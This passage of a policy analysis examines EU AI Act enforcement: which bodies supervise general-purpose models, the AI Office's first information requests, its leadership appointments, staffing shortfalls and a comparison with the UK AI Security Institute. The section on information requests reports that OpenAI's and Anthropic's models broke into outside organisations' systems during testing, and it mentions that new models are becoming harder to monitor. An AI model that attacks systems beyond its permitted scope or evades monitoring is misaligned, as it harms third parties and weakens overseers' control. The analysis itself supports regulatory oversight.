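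The preamble to the Omnibus lists the delay, along with late technical standards, among the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The delay also weakens the right that governments gained to request action from the AI Office. A national authority must send its request through the contact point, so a country without one has no clear way to use that right.

The delay is a better argument for supervising the largest developers centrally than for centralising all enforcement. A company that sells in every member state should not escape scrutiny because one of them was slow to choose a regulator. If all enforcement had been centralised, the AI Office would still have lacked the national authorities' specialists.

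### One model, two products

Suppose company A trains a general-purpose model and offers the public a chatbot that runs on it. Company B, an unrelated firm, pays to use the same model in a tool that ranks job applicants.

| | A's chatbot | B's recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's 2021 proposal | National authority | National authority |
| AI Act as adopted in 2024 | AI Office, but not exclusively | National authority |
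| Act as amended in 2026 | AI Office alone | National authority |

Under the 2021 proposal, nobody would have supervised A's model itself. National authorities would have checked that A told people they were talking to a machine and that B's tool met the requirements for high-risk systems. Since 2024 the Act has made the Commission responsible for supervising the model, whether it is used in A's chatbot or B's tool.

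If B's tool rejects older applicants because of a bias in the model, the national authority can order B to correct or withdraw the tool. It cannot order A to change the model, but it can ask the AI Office for information about it. The Commission can act against A if A has broken the rules for general-purpose models. For now the national authority has little to enforce, since most requirements for recruitment tools apply only from 2 December 2027.

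If A bought B, the AI Office would take over supervision of the tool, because the tool and the model would then belong to the same group. The Office would also take over if B's tool became part of LinkedIn, which the Commission designated as a very large platform in 2023. In both cases, national authorities would still supervise the employers who use the tool. The boundary is clear enough for a company to apply, but it depends on who owns a product and where it runs, not on how much harm it could do.

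### The first information requests and what followed

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been "very cooperative" until then, but now expected developers to have worked out which rules applied to them and prepared their documents. Those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

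Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies received one, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. The article adds that the copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the office or had not published a summary of their training data.

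The office had also opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on other firms' models, and whistleblowers. It may need them, because a regulator that relies on developers' answers will struggle to discover what those answers leave out.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during testing. The disclosure exposed doubt about whether the Act covers testing before release. Benifei, the former co-rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

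The Commission's public language then became firmer. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside organisations during tests. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

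*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. But Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. The Commission's case looks stronger if the model was already on sale, or if the developer's safety procedures also covered models that were. If the model existed only inside the company, the exclusion is a serious obstacle.

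Uuk summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups, researchers and two MEPs urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

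## Who runs the AI Office, and whether it has enough people

In April 2024, about four weeks after Parliament approved the AI Act, three MEPs (a Green, a liberal and a Christian Democrat) jointly asked the Commission how it would choose the director of its AI Office, how it would attract leading candidates, and whether those candidates would appear at public hearings in Parliament. In *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024) called for an international expert with a proven record who understood both the technology and its governance. The director would also have to withstand "unprecedented lobbying efforts" and offer working conditions good enough to keep talented staff.

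In March the Commission had already told Euronews that it would start looking for a director only after the Act was formally adopted, and that "commission procedures will apply" to management posts, as Kroet (2024) reported in *Commission to look for head of AI Office*. Those procedures did not allow for hearings in Parliament. In May Roberto Viola, the head of DG CNECT, would not discuss the selection, according to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024).

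Parliament holds such hearings for some independent posts. That June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that the Commission would shortlist at least three candidates for the EU's next Data Protection Supervisor, and Parliament would question them in public. The three MEPs were asking for a similar process for the head of a Commission department, a few months after Parliament had given up on making the office independent.

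### The appointments of 2024

In spring 2024, Tudorache, the co-rapporteur, and Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, were discussed in Brussels as possible heads of the AI Office. The Commission confirmed Sioli on 29 May (Brandstätter and Hersey, 2024, *EU AI Office unveils broader structure and plans for guidance*).

The office's new structure took effect on 16 June, and Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) named the heads of four of its five units. Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy at DG CNECT, took charge of regulation and compliance. Cécile Huet would run AI and robotics, Małgorzata Nikowska innovation and policy coordination, and Martin Bailey AI's benefits to society. The AI safety unit had no head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser.

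The French news service Contexte reported in June that Tudorache would lead the AI safety unit, according to Table.Media (2024), but he never took the post.

### Outside scientists or experienced officials

Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel, of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argued for outsiders in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, a little over 100 days after the office's launch. They were writing about the scientific adviser, not the director. They argued that good researchers want to work under a scientist they respect, so a weak appointment would harm all later recruitment. They also thought it very unlikely that the EU institutions already employed someone suitable. The British and American AI safety institutes had recruited their senior staff from the industry. Within three months of its founding, the British institute had hired people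 with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies.

There was also a good case for appointing officials, especially as director. DG CNECT's units were already doing the office's work while the Act awaited adoption, and the first bans would apply within months. The Commission had identified 64 things the office had to deliver, according to Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development*. Sioli could start on them at once, whereas a scientist from outside would first have had to learn how the Commission drafts rules and gets governments to agree to them. Procedural experience also matters in enforcement, because a court can overturn a fine if the Commission has mishandled the case, even if the technical findings are sound.

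This argument is much weaker for the AI safety unit. Its staff have to judge whether a developer's tests show that a model is safe, and knowing EU procedure doesn't help much with that. The Commission planned for officials to manage the office and a leading scientist to advise them. That was sensible in principle, but the Commission filled the officials' posts first.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the office oversaw in 2024 and 2025, suggests that officials can work well with outside experts. The Commission appointed 13 of them to lead the drafting. They missed the deadline of 2 May 2025, but 27 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed the code by mid-September.

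### The two empty posts

The AI safety unit went 18 months without a permanent head. The Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to the post in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy, so the Commission had again preferred someone who knew government. By then the code of practice was finished and the rules for general-purpose models had applied for four months.

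The unit hired specialists during the vacancy. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, names Simon Möller from Google, Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute and Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. The unit therefore had technical knowledge, but no permanent head to set its priorities or argue for it within DG CNECT.

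The lead scientific adviser was to guide all the office's scientific work on general-purpose models, particularly how it tests them. The Commission first looked for candidates among its own staff and those of other EU institutions, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. It found nobody suitable and opened the post to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel had predicted that an internal search would struggle.

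External applications for the post of lead scientific adviser on AI closed in December 2024. Five months later the Commission had received dozens but had not chosen anyone, according to Kroet, in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. It preferred a European, perhaps because in 2023 its choice for chief competition economist, the American Fiona Scott Morton, withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from President Macron. The Commission had defended choosing her by pointing out that EU rules allow institutions to employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions, so its preference for a European adviser was at least partly political.

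The scientific adviser post was still empty when Delescluse's appointment became known, and Bertuzzi expected further changes in the office's leadership after a recent departure. The Commission does not appear to have announced an adviser since. The office has had to judge developers' answers to its first information requests, apparently without the scientist meant to guide that work.

### Borrowing expertise from a scientific panel

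The Act also gives the AI Office a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms and advise it on systemic risks and on how to classify and test models. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The panel can therefore make up for some missing specialists, though its members do not run investigations or prepare decisions.

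EU governments had to approve the Commission's rules for the scientific panel, and they used this power to obtain national quotas, as Zenner (2025) explains in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Each member state was to have at least one expert, and 80% of the members, or 48 people, had to come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a specialist in such a young field. The rules allowed the Commission to leave out a country with no qualified candidate, and he urged it to do so.

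He wanted world-renowned researchers, people who had tested models independently of the companies, and members in their 20s and 30s with time to do the work. He complained that Europe's earlier expert groups had consisted of generalists and had produced mixed results. To show the value of younger specialists, he cited the code of practice, whose vice-chairs had put in a great many hours. Zenner was less worried about ties to industry, as long as enough members had none. Accepting some ties is reasonable in a small field, but only if the Commission checks and publishes them.

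By November 2026 the panel had a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, according to Uuk. Both fit the profile Zenner wanted, since they had worked on the risks of advanced AI for years, Ó hÉigeartaigh in academia and Moës in think tanks. Their appointments are little evidence of whether the other 58 members fit it too.

The advisory forum, which represents companies and civil society, was set up late. Applications closed in September 2025, and in April 2026 civil society groups complained to Sioli in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The forum did not elect its two co-chairs until 16 November 2026.

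### The dispute over the industrial AI envoy

In June 2026 MEPs also challenged Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as special envoy for industrial AI. The post is outside the AI Office. Snabe advises the Commission on how to speed up the use of AI in industry and has no role in enforcement.

Benifei and 40 other centre-left MEPs asked the Commission to publish Snabe's mandate, the selection procedure and its assessment of conflicts of interest, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*. Some lawmakers said Siemens had tried to weaken the AI Act during the negotiations. The Commission replied that the post was unpaid and would end in March 2027, and that Snabe had suspended his advisory board memberships at Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai. It saw no conflict in his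 position at Siemens, which is the hardest part of the reply to accept because Siemens sells industrial AI and stands to gain from the policy he advises on.

### How many people work there

In May 2024 the Commission planned an office of 140 people. Eunews (2024) reported that Thierry Breton, then commissioner for the internal market, promised it would have "the necessary expertise". In December 2024 the office had about 85 staff, only around 30 of whom worked on the AI Act, according to Voss's *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). That month the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024) gave the end of 2025 as the date for reaching 140.

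The office seems to have met that target roughly on time or a few months late. In a parliamentary reply in 2026, before enforcement began, Henna Virkkunen said it had more than 140 staff, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. But in autumn 2025 the office had 125 people and hoped to add 35 by the end of the year, and it fell short of that.

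Reports of the AI safety unit's staff numbers differ slightly. Stan (2026) gave the lowest figure in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A Commission official gave a slightly higher one in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, and the New York Times counted about 40, according to Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

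| Date | Whole AI Office | AI safety unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | No figure | Voss |
| May 2025 | 100 | No figure | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | More than 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | No figure | 36 | Stan |
| Around August 2026 | 145 | 38 | Tech Policy Press |
| September 2026 | No figure | About 40 | Uuk |

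The AI safety unit does not seem to have grown during 2026. Virkkunen's figure is the earliest for that year and among the highest, so the unit may have lost people before the summer, or the sources may count temporary staff differently.

The regulation and compliance unit had 34 people around August. The two units that enforce the Act therefore had about 72 between them, half of the office's total of 145 and more than twice the number Voss had counted at the end of 2024. The other half works on matters such as research funding, innovation policy and international projects.

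### The 38 extra posts

On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, the Associated Press reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office by 38 people (ABC News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). These are separate from the 38 people who already worked in the AI safety unit. Tech Policy Press describes the new posts as a proposal by the Commission, so they were less certain than the report suggested.

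The European Commission's job advertisement, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), offered about 40 contract posts over the course of 2027, probably the same new posts. The Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel recruitment, depending on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technical specialists, so only some of the recruits would be able to test a model.

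In November 2025 the Commission planned to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run the new sandbox, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The later, smaller figure may leave out staff the Commission meant to move from other work. Even if the Commission fills all 40 contract posts and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 112 people at the end of 2027.

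### Why hiring is slow

Sioli said in Kroet (2024), *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer*, that the office had received more than 500 applications by May 2024. But it is much harder to find people who know how developers train and test the most capable models and who will accept the Commission's terms.

Pay is the most obvious problem. In 2025 the office advertised salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at the leading companies could earn more than $1 million. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who works on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but were not competitive in this one. The Commission's fixed pay scales leave little room to offer a particular candidate more.

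The contracts are also short. A contract agent starts with one year and can stay for at most six. That may be enough for a young researcher, but a large case can take years to investigate and years more in court, so the people who built it may leave before a judge rules on it.

Candidates must also pass an EU selection test and know two EU languages. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced technology, told Transformer that the process takes months and that some people accept other jobs while they wait. In the 2026 round, applications closed on 8 September for jobs due to start in 2027.

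Contract staff must be EU citizens, which excludes most researchers in the United States and, since Brexit, most British ones. The Commission also tries to balance nationalities among the 27 member states, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, thought this was an unspoken political wish rather than a fixed rule. Siddhi Pal, of the think tank Interface, considered the pool of European specialists very small, since many move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Relaxing the citizenship rule would widen the pool but would not make salaries more attractive, so it would probably help most with researchers who care more about public service than pay.

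### A fair comparison with the UK

Critics often compare the office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but has no law to enforce. In August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. The office's closest counterpart is its AI safety unit, which had 36 to 40 people a year later. Virkkunen said that most of them had technical backgrounds, which implies about 20 to 40 technical staff. By these figures, the institute has two to four times as many technical staff as the unit.

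In December 2024 Voss calculated that one country had five times the EU's capacity for overseeing AI, because its institute had over 150 staff and Brussels had 30. The 30 included people who worked on other parts of the Act, so the gap in expertise on advanced models was probably larger.

The institute began with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations that Transformer cites. The budgets are harder to compare because the AI Office's figure may not include salaries for the Commission's officials, who came from DG CNECT's existing staff.

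The institute grew faster partly because the British government gave it unusual freedom to pay more than most of the civil service and to hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two members of the AI Office moved there in 2025. The Commission could copy some of this, but its staff rules apply to all EU institutions, and it cannot on its own change them for one department.

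The AI Office can also oblige developers to cooperate, which the institute cannot. This saves negotiation but creates legal work, because every formal step must hold up in court. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Looking Ahead* that the two bodies' mandates overlap, and considered how far they might work together. Shared testing methods would be a good place to start, since they would save effort without requiring either body to hand over a developer's secrets.

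### Demands for more staff, and the Commission's reply

Voss had asked for more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. He based that number on the Commission's plans for enforcing the Digital Services Act, for which Virkkunen had promised a team of 200. The units had about a third of that when enforcement began. The Digital Services Act is an imperfect comparison, because it covers many large platforms, while only a few companies develop the most capable models. But those companies release new models several times a year, and the office must keep up with all of them.

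Eight think tanks and dozens of experts made a more gradual demand in an open letter, asking the Commission to increase the staff from 36 to 160 by 2030. The Czech site AI Founders, which described the letter in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), presents the 36 as the EU's whole enforcement team, but that figure matches the size of the AI safety unit. The letter therefore seems to ask for a unit more than four times as large, not for the whole office to grow from 145 to 160. The site expects a team of the present size to act mainly on complaints and to move to systematic checks only as it grows.

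Touzet, an expert quoted by Tech Policy Press, concluded that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This is sensible for now. More than 30 companies received the first information requests, about one for each member of the AI safety unit, and dividing effort evenly among them would leave too few people for the most dangerous models. But the office must first know which models those are, and a company outside the leading group may train one unexpectedly.

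In autumn 2026, after the summer's incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He also thought the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. Voss belongs to the same party as von der Leyen, so this was not routine opposition. His second complaint points to a problem that more staff would not solve, because a larger unit would still need the commissioners' approval for its most important decisions.

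The open letter to EU leaders in November stressed that the EU should be able to check what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used or what their tests found, because the strictest duties rest largely on those declarations. Checking such claims takes equipment and access as well as people.

Virkkunen had defended the Commission before enforcement began, in her reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP. After the news about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking capabilities, Müller had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen pointed to the AI safety unit's technical staff, particularly its cybersecurity experts, and to support from DG CNECT's cybersecurity unit and the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos. She also mentioned the binding powers the office would have from August.

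The defence is convincing on cybersecurity, where the Commission can draw on specialists across the EU institutions. It is less convincing on other risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over a model, for which Virkkunen named no comparable support. It also does not address how many investigations the office could run at once.

Since July 2026 the law has required the AI Office to have adequate resources, which gives its critics a new legal argument. But "adequate" is open to interpretation. The MEPs and governments that want stronger enforcement will also have to agree to fund it in the coming budgets.
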